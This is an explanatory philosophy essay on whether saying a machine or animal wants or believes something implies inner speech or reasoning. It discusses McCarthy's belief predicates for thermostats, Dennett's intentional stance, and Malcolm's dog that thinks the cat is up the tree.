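# Does saying that a machine or an animal wants something imply that it reasons or talks to itself?

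## What the question asks, and what "inner reasoning" can mean

People use the same verbs for animals and machines as they use for one another. They say that a chess program wants to win, that a dog thinks the cat is up the tree, or that a thermostat believes the room is too cold. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether a speaker who says such things is claiming that something in the animal or machine reasons, perhaps in silent words, or only that it is in a state that helps to explain and predict its behaviour. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, asked when it might be legitimate to say of a machine that it "knows I want a reservation to Boston", that it can supply one, and that it won't.

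The complaint implies that the program has some information about the customer and an ability it is unwilling to use. Someone who says "won't" rules out "can't", and the two problems need different remedies. McCarthy describes how the upstairs rooms of his own house grew too hot because a controller tried to shut off the hot water and couldn't, as the valve was stuck. A plumber can fix that, but a booking program that won't sell the seat needs a different request or a different rule. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), a popular article that grew out of the earlier paper, McCarthy gives an everyday example: a bank's teller machine won't pay out because it knows the account is empty. He adds that nobody has to credit the machine with the thought "There's no money in his account". Its designers built it to act as if it had that thought, and a customer who wants cash would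 do well to treat it that way.

An objector would say that this concession loses the argument. If no such thought occurs in the machine, then it doesn't know or refuse anything, and "won't" is a figure of speech borrowed from people, who hear a request, consider it and decline.

### States, contents and episodes

Philosophers call a state intentional when it is about something, as a belief about the earth or a fear of dogs is. This sense of the word has nothing to do with acting on purpose. If a "that" clause can express what the state is about, as in "Galileo believes that the earth moves", the state is a propositional attitude and the clause states its content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* divides most of these attitudes into two groups by their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world and is false if it doesn't, while a desire is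 satisfied only when the world comes to match it.

Two systems can represent the same content but have different attitudes to it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) contrasts an AI system that believes a war has broken out with one that has a war as its goal. Predicting what each system will do requires knowing its attitude as well as the content.

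A content is also distinct from any sentence that expresses it. Galileo believed that the earth moves, but he presumably did not say so in English; he might have said "La terra si muove". An English speaker reports the same belief in different words. The encyclopedia traces to the philosophers Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell the view that Galileo and the English speaker both believe the same proposition, which indefinitely many sentences in many languages can express.

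At any given moment, most of a person's beliefs are inactive. Chalmers believes that Paris is the capital of France even while he is asleep. In the encyclopedia's example, someone may want for months to propose to a partner but think of it only now and then. These are standing states, lasting conditions that show in what a person does or would do if the occasion arose. An episode happens at a particular time, as when a thought crosses someone's mind or a player weighs a sacrifice. The desire to propose becomes active when it combines with the belief that now is the moment and leads to the proposal. An active state need not be conscious, let alone put into words. According to the encyclopedia, an attitude can steer a person's behaviour without the person noticing it, and other people are sometimes better placed to recognise it. Chalmers applies the distinction to neural networks. Standing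 attitudes would be in the weights, the numbers that training produces, and active ones would be in the activations, which change with each input.

### Four things an ascription might imply

An ascription is an observer's statement that a system has a certain attitude. Someone who suspects that an ascription tacitly implies "inner reasoning" could mean any of the following by that phrase.

- (a) Inner speech, which is silent talk to oneself in a natural language such as English.
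- (b) Sentences in an inner code, a system of sentence-like symbols in which a mind or machine computes, whether or not it speaks any natural language. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called it the language of thought.
- (c) Deliberation that does not run in sentences. The system compares options or works out consequences, but with images, maps or numbers.
- (d) Nothing beyond a standing state.

An adult choosing a flight may do most of this within a minute. She has a lasting wish to see her sister, pictures the two airports, and silently tells herself "not the six o'clock again". If Fodor is right, she is also computing in an inner code the whole time. In simpler systems, some of these four occur without the others.

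McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting and off when it is a degree above, and otherwise changes nothing. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about anything else, not even whether the heat is on. McCarthy says that it does no reasoning, and that the internal structure of "The room is too cold" belongs to "our language, not its". If the ascription is true, it is true only in sense (d), but one may doubt that it is true. McCarthy admits that nobody needs the notion of belief to understand a thermostat and that he makes the claim partly as a provocation. Chalmers is more cautious and writes that a thermostat may have no propositional attitudes in the ordinary sense, but that it plausibly represents one temperature and aims at another. He counts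 these as "generalized" propositional attitudes, a wider class that lets him sidestep some of the argument about whether such systems have minds.

A classic chess program generates its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and its own answers to those. It scores the positions at the end of each line and plays the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies. This is deliberation by any fair standard, and it involves no English. The program's want to win shows in its scoring, which ranks a won position above a drawn one, so the program doesn't need a line that reads "I want to win". A programmer could instead build a program that reasons with sentences. In 1959 McCarthy proposed one that stores sentences of formal logic in its memory, infers new ones from them, and does what it concludes will advance its goals. Sense (b) fits such a program without controversy, because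 somebody put sentences inside it.

The dog is a harder case, since nobody designed it. It has chased the cat across a garden and stands with its forepaws on a tree trunk, barking upwards. It is in some lasting state, since it will stay there for a while and would presumably run to the next tree if the cat jumped across. The dog has no language, so it has no inner speech. But it may have ruled out the other trees, or it may just have followed a scent to where the scent stopped. Its barking sounds the same whether or not its brain works in sentence-like symbols. Chalmers mentions another possibility, map-like representations, which mice and bees seem to have. These can be true or false of a place although their parts are not arranged like the parts of a sentence.

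A speaker can say that a machine or an animal wants something without settling any of this. McCarthy writes in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* that someone who says "The dog wants to go out" does not claim that the dog can form the thought "I want to go out" from separate parts, and takes no position on whether the dog knows that it is a dog.

### The objection in steps

The case against such talk starts from the grammar of wanting.

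1. To want something is to want that something be so.
2. "That something be so" is a sentence.
3. So whoever wants must hold that sentence before the mind.
4. A system without language cannot hold a sentence before the mind.
5. Therefore a system without language wants nothing.

The same argument, applied to "believe" instead of "want", implies that a cat can't believe the door is locked, because a cat doesn't hold any sentence to be true. Sceptics about animal minds have made this argument. Four views of belief and desire lead to the following responses.

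| View | Wanting is wanting that something be so (1) | The clause is a sentence (2) | The wanter must hold it before the mind (3) | No language, no sentence before the mind (4) | Conclusion (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascriptions are tools of prediction | keeps | keeps, for the speaker's language | rejects | can grant | rejects |
| Wanting is a standing state | keeps | keeps | rejects | can grant | rejects |
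| Beliefs and desires are sentences in an inner code | keeps | keeps | keeps a weaker form: a sentence in the system, perhaps out of its view | rejects, if "language" means a natural one | rejects |
| Only language users have beliefs and desires | keeps | keeps | does not need it | keeps | keeps, on other grounds |

Step 1 is less certain than it looks in the table. On the face of it, a dog wants the cat, not for something to be the case, and some philosophers hold that some intentional states have an object but no proposition. Chalmers mentions worship as an example. I doubt this makes much difference to the argument, because the objector can rephrase the claim as "the dog wants that it have the cat".

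The argument depends on step 3, which is open to two objections. First, "that sentence" is initially the speaker's sentence, and the objector gives no reason to think it is also in the wanter's head. Galileo's Italian shows that the two can differ even between people. McCarthy and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treat ascriptions as tools of prediction, can press this objection. Second, "hold before the mind" describes an episode, but a person can go on wanting to propose for weeks without such an episode. Those who take wanting to be a standing state build on this second objection.

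Fodor concedes more to the objector. He agrees that anything that believes or wants has a sentence inside it, but he thinks the sentence is in an inner code, which a dog could have without knowing English.

The philosopher Donald Davidson reached the objector's conclusion by a different argument. Fellows (2000), in *Animal belief*, finds that argument inadequate and extends it. On Fellows's version, a creature can believe something only if it can tell true beliefs from false ones, and a change in its beliefs from a change in the world. Fellows holds that these abilities require fixed beliefs and counterfactual thought (thought about how things would be if circumstances were different), and that both require language. If that is right, "The dog thinks the cat is up the tree" is false because the dog lacks an ability that a person has even while silent or asleep. So even on this argument, saying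 that a creature believes something would imply that it has a language, but not that it is talking to itself.

### Plato's talk of the soul with itself

The idea that thinking is silent speech is much older than computers. In Plato's *Theaetetus* (189e–190a), Socrates describes thinking as a conversation the soul has with itself, in which it asks questions and answers them, affirming and denying. When the soul reaches a decision, slowly or suddenly, and no longer doubts, Socrates calls that its opinion, which he defines as a statement made silently to oneself. If he is right, step 3 follows for belief, because anyone who holds an opinion has said it inwardly, and so a creature that cannot speak has no opinions.

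The passage supports the objector less than this suggests. Socrates warns Theaetetus that he is describing how the matter appears to him and does not know the description to be true. He also applies it to a particular puzzle, how anyone can hold a false opinion by mistaking one thing for another. Nobody, sane or mad, seriously tells himself that an ox must be a horse, so if opinion is inner talk, it seems that nobody could make this kind of mistake. The description also fails to distinguish weighing an answer, which is an episode, from the resulting opinion, which may last for years.

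Readers have also disagreed about what kind of talk Plato meant. *Plato and the "Internal Dialogue"* interprets it as several voices coming together in a process that involves the body and is associated with breathing, and argues against finding in it either a universal language of thought or the modern notion of a private inner space. If this is right, Plato is a poor precedent for the inner code, and his "talk" is only loosely inner speech in sense (a).

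### What an ascription entails and what it makes likely

Suppose a dog's owner says that the dog wants to go out, and a visitor infers that it is reasoning. The visitor may be right, even though the owner has not said so. One statement entails another when the first cannot be true while the second is false. For example, if a woman is a widow, it must be true that she once had a spouse. It is also likely that she is over fifty, but this inference rests on what we know about marriages and deaths, and it might not hold in a country at war.

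A rough test for entailment is to assert the first statement, deny the second, and see whether a contradiction results. "She is a widow who never married" is contradictory. "She still wants to move to Lisbon, though she hasn't given it a thought all week" is an ordinary thing to say, and because it describes an adult who has a language, nobody can dismiss it as loose talk about animals. So wanting does not entail a current episode of inner speech. The test is of little use on the inner code, because Fodor's claim is a theory of how beliefs and desires work. Knowing how English is used can't confirm or refute that theory, just as it can't show that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen.

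The word "must" makes step 3 a claim of entailment, so counting how often people talk to themselves will not establish it. Even if a silent sentence accompanied every human want, that would not show that an animal or a machine needs one to want something.

The probability that a system does a particular kind of reasoning, given that someone says it wants something, depends heavily on what else is known about that kind of system. For a thermostat whose wiring is in plain view, the probability is about zero. For a game-playing program that beats strong players from positions nobody has met before, the probability is high that it works some things out during play, because there are far too many possible games to store a reply to each. Saying that the program wants something still gives no reason to expect it to reason in English. For the dog, the probability depends on what experiments show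 that dogs can work out, and the verb "want" adds very little evidence.

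## The view that ascriptions are tools of prediction

McCarthy and Dennett both hold that an observer who says what a machine believes or wants is recording information about it, usually to predict what it will do or to fix it. McCarthy worked out rules for choosing which beliefs to ascribe, while Dennett concentrated on what an observer gains by ascribing beliefs at all.

### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

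In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy calls an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person. Suppose a travel agent knows that a flight is full. Her customers can expect that she won't sell them a seat and will tell them why if they ask. If someone tells them that the airline's reservation computer knows the flight is full, they can expect much the same from the computer.

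McCarthy calls an ascription useful when it helps someone understand a machine's structure, work out what it did or will do, or repair or improve it. He thinks ascriptions are most useful for things whose structure we know very incompletely, though they are most straightforward for machines of known structure. He adds that they are perhaps never logically required, even for people.

The hardest case for McCarthy is a program whose complete listing we have, because anyone could find out what it will do by simulating it, without mentioning belief. He gives six reasons for ascribing beliefs to it anyway.

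1. We may know the program but not its state at a given moment, and a belief may be the easiest way to put what we have found out about that state.
2. The simulation may be a billion times too slow, or we may not know enough about the program's surroundings to run it. A person can often work out the effects of a belief without any computer.
3. Beliefs can support general statements about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations would yield.
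4. The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing.
5. They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging. A programmer can diagnose a false belief first, and then read only enough of the listing to see how the program came to have it.
6. The difference between two programs may be easiest to describe as a difference in what they believe.

McCarthy's example of such debugging is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. When a user complains that the system won't run his program, a maintainer might guess that the system believes that he doesn't want to run it, that he has just run it, or that he has used up his quota. The maintainer can often test these guesses while knowing surprisingly little about how the system works internally.

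All six reasons come from limits on what observers can find out, but McCarthy doubts that even an observer who knew everything could do without such ascriptions. He imagines robots that live inside the mathematician John Conway's game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The robots know the rule and the starting position, so they can compute the history of their world, but only more slowly than it happens. No method could outrun events in every case, because a robot could then predict its own next act and do something else, making the prediction false. McCarthy claims, without proof, that a robot competing with others would still have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to them.

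### B(s, p) and the choice between sets of beliefs

If we know how a machine is built, we can define a predicate B(s, p) that is true when the machine in state s believes the sentence p. A bank's computer, for example, has a state in which an account's balance is below zero. Without further constraints, B could pair that state with "The customer is overdrawn" or, absurdly, with "Napoleon won at Waterloo". McCarthy thought no general formula could settle, for every machine in every world, which states amount to which beliefs.

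McCarthy proposed testing candidate predicates with a second-order predicate, β(W, M, B), which is true when B is a good notion of belief for the machine M in the world W. It is second-order because it applies to another predicate. Whether B is good depends on all the beliefs it ascribes across the machine's states. They should be the beliefs we would expect M to have, whether or not they are true. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, a customer complains that the computer thinks he is overdrawn because it doesn't yet know about yesterday's deposit. A good B should ascribe this false belief to the computer.

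The observer chooses the language L of the sentences p for convenience. McCarthy writes that there is "no assumption that the machine explicitly represents sentences" of L. This is his answer to the objection that wanting something requires having a sentence in mind. He notes that someone writing in English could systematically use French sentences to state a system's beliefs. He intends the method to cover Chinese people, dogs, corporations and thermostats.

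The bank's computer illustrates McCarthy's criteria for a good B. In any state, its beliefs should include the more obvious consequences of some of its other beliefs. If it believes that an account holds $40, it should also believe that the account won't cover a $100 cheque. Its beliefs should change in a reasonable way. New ones should follow at least plausibly from old ones, or arrive as messages or observations, and the computer should drop the belief "The customer is overdrawn" when it receives the record of a large enough deposit. Its beliefs should also be as consistent as possible, though McCarthy admits that we sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines and people.

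If we also count some of the beliefs as goals, of the form "It would be good if ...", then the machine should do what it believes will achieve them. The more of its behaviour the ascription B explains this way, the better. The teller machine that won't pay out from an empty account meets this condition if we give it the goal of paying out no more than customers hold. If the bank's computer also prints letters, its beliefs should include what it asserts in them, unless we ascribe to it a goal that involves lying.

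The last criterion is economy. Suppose that, in every state, B₂ ascribes all the beliefs B₁ does, plus others. If B₁ accounts for every output and change of state that B₂ does, McCarthy prefers B₁. He also prefers a B that fits a family of machines to one that fits a single machine.

McCarthy's criteria for a good belief predicate B are vague, and he thinks they should stay rather vague. Several predicates may meet them, so a system counts as believing p only if every reasonably good B ascribes that belief to it. McCarthy does not expect these predicates to differ much, and he compares finding one to solving a cryptogram. Nobody proves that a cryptogram has only one solution, but people almost never find two unless the message is very short. A program built to reason from stored sentences provides a check on the criteria, because we know which beliefs a good B should ascribe to it. McCarthy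 says it would be embarrassing if the criteria rated an entirely different set of beliefs as highly.

### The thermostat worked through

Suppose someone sets McCarthy's thermostat to 20 °C. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* pairs its states with beliefs as follows.

| Room temperature | State of the thermostat | Ascribed belief | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 °C or below | "cold" signal | The room is too cold | turns the heat on |
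| between 19 and 21 °C | no signal | The room is OK | leaves the heat as it is |
| 21 °C or above | "hot" signal | The room is too hot | turns the heat off |

The middle row shows why the thermostat needs no belief about whether the heat is on. At 20 °C, the heat may be on because the room is warming up or off because it is cooling down, and the thermostat is in the same state either way.

McCarthy finds that most of the criteria hold. The thermostat's beliefs come from observation, are consistent, and lead to action that serves its one goal, that the room be OK. He says the beliefs are consistent because they are independent of one another, but a simpler reason is that the thermostat has only one of them at a time. Its only communications are commands, so there are no assertions to compare with its beliefs. Economy rules out any extra belief, such as that the furnace burns gas, because the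 thermostat would switch at the same temperatures without it.

He doesn't test the criterion of obvious consequences, which can conflict with economy. "The room is too cold" obviously implies "The room is not too hot". If L contains that second sentence, the thermostat should believe it, but economy is a reason not to ascribe a belief that explains no further behaviour. An observer can avoid the conflict by choosing an L that contains only the three sentences in the table. This is allowed, but the result then depends heavily on the observer's choice of language.

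A second predicate, which gives the thermostat one belief about what the temperature should be and another about what it is, works about as well. McCarthy can't say which predicate is better in general, but he would use the second to allow for a faulty thermometer. So even his simplest example has two acceptable readings, although they are similar.

Ascribing beliefs to thermostats is more useful for understanding them as a class than for understanding a single one. One thermostat may contain a metal strip that bends as it warms and another an electronic sensor, but the same three beliefs fit both. McCarthy also considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because a repairer would then look for the fault beyond the thermostat.

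### Dennett's three stances

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett considers a chess player who wants to predict a computer opponent's next move. The player can take any of three stances towards the machine. A move from *True Believers* (1981), where Dennett returned to the subject, can illustrate all three. The player has left a knight where the computer can take it, but the computer would eventually lose a rook if it did. The table uses the conventional piece values.

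| Stance | What you need to know | Why you predict that it will leave the knight alone | What could make you wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | the state of the circuits and the laws of physics | You trace the currents from your keystroke to the printed reply, which is some other move. | an error in an enormous calculation |
| Design | the program | You follow its instructions. It counts 3 points for a knight and 5 for a rook, finds that the capture leaves it 2 points down, and picks a line that ends level. | a breakdown |
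| Intentional | the rules, the position and the machine's goals | It knows that taking the knight would lose the rook, and it doesn't want that. | a breakdown or a weak design, such as a program that looks only one move ahead |

By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict the moves from the code. Dennett remarks that a player can consistently refuse to ask what the machine wants and "accept its checkmates". The same person might use the design stance when improving the program and the physical stance when repairing the hardware.

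*True Believers* describes how to take the intentional stance. You first decide to treat the system as a rational agent. You then work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what desires it ought to have. Finally, you predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. By default, you credit it with the truths that matter to it and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie. The predictions are often inexact. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering, and you may not be able to predict which one the system will play, but you can still rule out most of the legal moves.

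Dennett argues in *Intentional Systems* that we learn almost nothing about the inside of a system from predicting its behavior successfully. He gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat to the left and cheese to the right, so we predict that it will go right. We may ascribe to it the belief that there is a cat to the left, the belief that if there is a cat to the left it had better not go left, and a rule of logic for drawing the conclusion from the two. Or we may drop the "if" belief and ascribe a rule that leads straight from a cat on the left to avoiding the left. The prediction is the same either way, so we can't tell from the mouse's success in reaching the cheese which ascription is right, let alone whether the mouse has a sentence in its head.

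Dennett would bet that if someone asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. He assumes they are competent and willing to answer, and he would make the same bet about any Martians we could converse with. Such a prediction assumes rationality but no particular design, so its success neither confirms nor refutes any theory of their design. Likewise, if an owner correctly predicts that her dog will run to the door because it wants to go out, her success is not evidence either way about whether the dog talks to itself.

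However, such predictions don't explain intelligence. Dennett says that a theorist who speaks of signals or messages in a brain is assuming that something there is intelligent enough to read them. The theorist then has to find mechanisms that do the reading without being little people themselves.

### True believers and the danger of saying too much

In 1971 Dennett left open whether the chess computer really has beliefs. We could call what we ascribe to it "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and make the same predictions. He goes further in *True Believers*, where he holds that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and voluminously is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, to believe that p is to be a system whose most predictive interpretation includes the belief that p.

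On this view, whether something has beliefs seems to depend on who is predicting its behavior. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from physics, as an engineer predicts what a thermostat will do. They would not need to ascribe beliefs to us, so from their point of view we might not have any.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians foresee the exact motions of his fingers as he dials. But countless other motions, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market. All of them would be orders for 500 shares, and a Martian who doesn't see this has missed a pattern that supports predictions. So people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective matter. This answer makes belief more than a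 convenience for those who can't calculate as fast as the Martians, though the pattern is still one in behaviour.

An interpreter can easily read too much into such a pattern. Dennett points out that nothing in a thermostat's mechanism is specific to heat, since one could connect it to a water tank or a train and it would then regulate the level or the speed. He therefore reduces its belief to something like "the A is too F", where A and F are blanks. If the device could also see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg in December is cold, and buy its own fuel, it would suit fewer and fewer other jobs, and it would become reasonable to ascribe to it beliefs about heat and about this room. McCarthy is similarly cautious in saying that his thermostat need not understand the concept "too cold". McCarthy's economy criterion, however, limits how many beliefs we ascribe, while Dennett is concerned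 with how much each one contains.

Dennett warns that human speech encourages the same mistake, because anyone who concentrates on desires put into words may come to think that beliefs and desires are in general like sentences stored in the head. A diner can ask for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, and Dennett doubts that anyone could have grounds to ascribe so specific a desire to a creature that couldn't say it. Language also forces people to be more precise than they were before they spoke.

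Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, writes that taking the intentional stance towards a system does not mean assuming that it explicitly encodes the beliefs and desires ascribed to it or that they become active in it as mental events, still less that they occur as conscious thoughts. They may not be explicitly represented at all until an interpreter puts them into words. Frankish wants interpreters to be sparing with such ascriptions because the words may be more definite than the behaviour that prompted them. He accepts that people also speak of beliefs as conscious thoughts, as in "It's just occurred to me that the offer ends today", but he regards this as an additional use of the vocabulary, built on the predictive use.

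Frankish tried the stance on ChatGPT 3.5 by asking it where the novelist Balzac was married. Someone who knows that its makers trained it to imitate conversation can predict that it will give a suitable reply, but to predict which reply, they have to treat the input as a meaningful question. Frankish concludes that language models have only a limited range of mental states, even on this generous approach.

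### Stones, cars and lightning

A critic may object that if prediction is all that matters, then stones have beliefs too. We can correctly predict that a stone on a hillside will stay put by saying that it wants to stay where it is and believes that it is already there.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy uses economy to exclude the stone. Let B₂ ascribe these beliefs to it and B₁ ascribe none. The stone has no outputs or changes of state to explain, so B₁ explains as much as B₂, and B₁ wins. Cars do change and behave, but McCarthy finds it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to them, although they are more complex than thermostats. He concludes that having beliefs isn't primarily a matter of complexity. (He was writing about the cars of the 1970s. One that brakes for pedestrians is a better candidate.)

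His argument about stones works only for those that "don't change and don't behave". A stone that rolls downhill does change, and an empty set of beliefs doesn't account for the rolling. Dennett has a reply that also covers this case. One could describe the lectern in his lecture room as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that beforehand, and the interpreter chose the beliefs to fit, so the stance adds no predictive power. The same is true of the rolling stone, since we can already predict its path from physics and ascribing desires to it doesn't improve the prediction.

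*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo 2024) shows mathematically that both replies need more than the requirement that a system act rationally on its beliefs. The paper describes a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each action after any history of inputs and actions. An observer then supposes that the system believes it is in a certain environment and wants a certain event, "success", to happen there at least once. This interpretation is permissible if no other policy would make success more likely in that environment.

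McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one permissible reading, possibly a trivial one on which success is impossible whatever the system does, so all policies are equally good. For a deterministic system, one that leaves nothing to chance, there is always a reading on which its actual policy is the only best one. This is true even of a lectern that could move but never does. They also show that, if memory and computing power are unlimited, an observer can always ascribe beliefs that change by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. Oddly, these beliefs generally have to be revised as if success had not yet occurred.

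In this model, two of McCarthy's criteria, rational action and reasonable change, exclude nothing, so economy or predictive gain must be used to rule readings out. Several readings usually fit the same system, which McGregor and colleagues count as a strength of their approach. McCarthy's expectation that the good readings will be similar therefore depends on a rule of economy. The model doesn't refute that expectation, because it has no such rule.

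Lightning is a harder case for Dennett than the lectern. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths, and thinking of it this way helped the electrician protect a water pump. Dennett admits that his examples range from serious ascriptions to "outright frauds", but he declines to draw a line between systems that really have beliefs and those we merely treat as if they had. His best defence is probably his requirement that ascriptions predict behaviour "voluminously". The electrician's remark supports one or two predictions about lightning, but a dog's wish to go out helps predict what it will do at the door, at the window and when someone picks up the lead.

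The philosopher Jonathan Bennett makes this kind of variety a condition for ascribing a want. His *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes an animal that seeks food in many ways in response to different sensory inputs. A physiologist would probably find nothing common to these activities that is absent from the rest of the animal's behaviour, so saying that the animal is seeking food unites facts that would otherwise stay separate. A single thermostat does poorly by this standard, because one mechanism explains every switch it makes. McCarthy could answer that the ascription unites the behaviour of thermostats built in different ways.

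### Structure or behaviour

McCarthy acknowledged that Dennett's reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines were very similar to his own, but they differ over what makes an ascription correct. For Dennett, an ascription is correct if it succeeds in predicting behaviour. McCarthy's B(s, p) pairs beliefs with internal states, and in a note to *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* he argues that definitions by structure are better than definitions by behaviour.

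He says that one mental quality can prevent another from showing. For example, I may think that you are thick-headed but be too polite to say so. It would also be hopeless to work out how a computer functions by defining each of its qualities through behaviour. An investigator would do better to posit a memory, an arithmetic unit and a control structure together and test the whole. His strongest argument that behaviour can't define a belief comes from engineering. Programmers build particular beliefs and goals into a program to make it behave in a certain way, but they could have obtained the same behaviour by other means, and sometimes the program doesn't behave as they hoped.

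Dennett first finds a system for which the intentional stance works, and only then looks for internal states to interpret as representations. In his view, a state counts as a representation because of its role in regulating the system's behaviour. He still thinks the system's internal organisation matters, since he believes only a richly organised device could be as versatile as a person. He even expects that human brains will turn out to use some version of an inner code, but he treats this as a separate empirical hypothesis that the success of the stance doesn't establish.

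This difference affects which beliefs McCarthy and Dennett would ascribe. McCarthy thought Dennett credited chess programs with too much. The programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, and no program could represent the fact that Black has a backward pawn on which White might put pressure. Dennett is prepared to say that the mouse believes a law of logic because it reasons in accordance with that law, but McCarthy would not say this of any system. Many programs could use a rule of inference, but a program would need a language with sentences about sentences to believe the rule.

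McCarthy also thought that Dennett asked for too much before ascribing anything. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), his notes on a version of Dennett's lecture, he calls its justification perhaps "overly pragmatist" and suggests that a system might have beliefs without having goals. He writes that insisting on a complete set of both would be like starting the number system at 2 to convince people who doubt that numbers make sense. He wanted more analysis of how systems physically represent beliefs, and he wondered whether the intentional stance was just one example of the design stance. In a later note, *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality* (1990), he says he aims to take the design stance further than Dennett had.

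*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a formal check based on a machine's internal structure rather than on how well the stances predict. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a mathematical description of a task in which the agent can't see everything that matters. Given a POMDP, the machine's internal states and the rules by which they change, one can check whether those states change as beliefs about the hidden part of the task should, and whether the machine acts optimally on them. Two machines with the same outward behaviour could get different results, for example if one computes its moves and the other reads them from a stored list.

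## The view that wanting and being willing are standing states, not episodes

While McCarthy and Dennett start from what an observer gains by ascribing beliefs and desires, Norman Malcolm and Gilbert Ryle, philosophers who studied how people ordinarily use words, start from what such ascriptions mean. They hold that "thinks", "wants" and "is willing" mostly describe how someone acts or would act, and that it is a mistake to assume every use of these words refers to an inner event.

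### Thinking and having the thought

Malcolm discussed animal minds in *Thoughtless brutes* (1972), a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)*, he was answering Descartes, who held that animals have no real sensations because they lack propositional representations. Malcolm replied that Descartes had exaggerated the role of such representations in people, but he did not claim to have found them in animals.

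Österman's *MacIntyre and Malcolm on the Continuity Between the Animal and the Human* describes Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat and then stands barking under a tree. Malcolm observed that we would naturally say the dog thinks the cat is up the tree, but not that it *has the thought*, because this implies that the dog has framed a proposition.

People can also think something without having the thought. Someone going downstairs in the dark steps onto what she takes to be the landing, finds one more stair, and stumbles. She says, "I thought that was the last one," and this is true, although no such thought had crossed her mind. She is reporting a standing state that showed in how she put her foot down. If Malcolm is right, the objector confuses thinking with having the thought in the third step, which holds that whoever wants or believes something must hold a sentence before the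 mind. Malcolm warned that "grammatical form is no index of psychological reality", so the fact that a verb takes a clause with "that" doesn't show that there is a sentence before the mind.

Malcolm's readers disagree about how much the wording matters. According to the encyclopedia, which uses a squirrel in its version of the example, Malcolm allows that the dog believes the squirrel is up the tree but denies that it believes *that* the squirrel is up the tree, because the extra word implies logical abilities a dog lacks. Österman suspects that he didn't mind which phrase people used, as long as they didn't treat the belief as something separate from what the dog does. Her reading is easier to defend, because English speakers often drop "that" without changing the meaning.

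Malcolm did set a limit. We understand the idea of a person's unspoken thoughts, he argued, because people have a practice of reporting later what they had thought but not said. Dogs have no such practice. According to the encyclopedia, he still ascribed some thoughts to them by analogy, because they take part in human language to a degree. Told to get the rabbit, Rover chases the rabbit and ignores the squirrel in the same field, and he does this sort of thing regularly. This limit fits badly with the rest of the view. A wolf that had chased a cat up a tree might behave just as the dog does without ever having learned a command. If "thinks" describes what the animal does, the wolf's lack of training shouldn't matter. (Davidson later used Malcolm's dog to argue that animals have no beliefs at all.)

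### Whether a belief is a source of behaviour

Malcolm later made a stronger claim. When a cat watches a mouse hole, we say it believes that a mouse may come out. Malcolm held that we are only placing what the cat is doing in the larger pattern of how cats go after mice. The cat's belief, he wrote, is "nothing other than this behaviour in these circumstances", and is not a source of that behaviour. Similarly, a baby who reaches for its bottle "believes" there is milk in it, meaning that it reaches for the bottle that has fed it before and would perhaps reject the bottle if it tasted chalky water.

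The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre raised the obvious difficulty. If the dog believes that the cat is up the tree, it presumably acts on that belief, so we should be able to ask whether the belief causes the barking or gives the dog a reason to bark. MacIntyre thought we may ask this only if we are justified in saying that the dog has beliefs. He thought we are, because a dog can notice that the cat isn't up the tree after all and change its behaviour. He took this to show a grasp of the difference between true and false that comes before language.

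Österman defends Malcolm by arguing that someone who says the dog believes the cat is up the tree is describing what the dog does, without adding information about what caused it. If we treat the belief as something that comes before the action, she argues, we are guessing at invisible states behind the behaviour, which MacIntyre himself wanted to avoid. She also accuses him of circular reasoning, since he infers an animal's reasoning from the same actions that show it. She denies that her position is behaviourism, because it doesn't reduce the mental to bodily movements. In her view, words such as "nervously" and "happily" describe behaviour directly rather than interpreting a more basic description of it.

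This reply seems to prove too little. "It's barking because it thinks the cat is up there" gives information about why the dog is barking, because it rules out other explanations, such as that the dog has seen an owl or wants its dinner. The belief also can't be the same thing as what the animal is doing at the moment. If a vacuum cleaner frightens the cat away from the mouse hole, the cat stops watching, but nobody would conclude that it has stopped believing there is a mouse. Malcolm's "larger pattern" has to include what the cat would do if the noise stopped.

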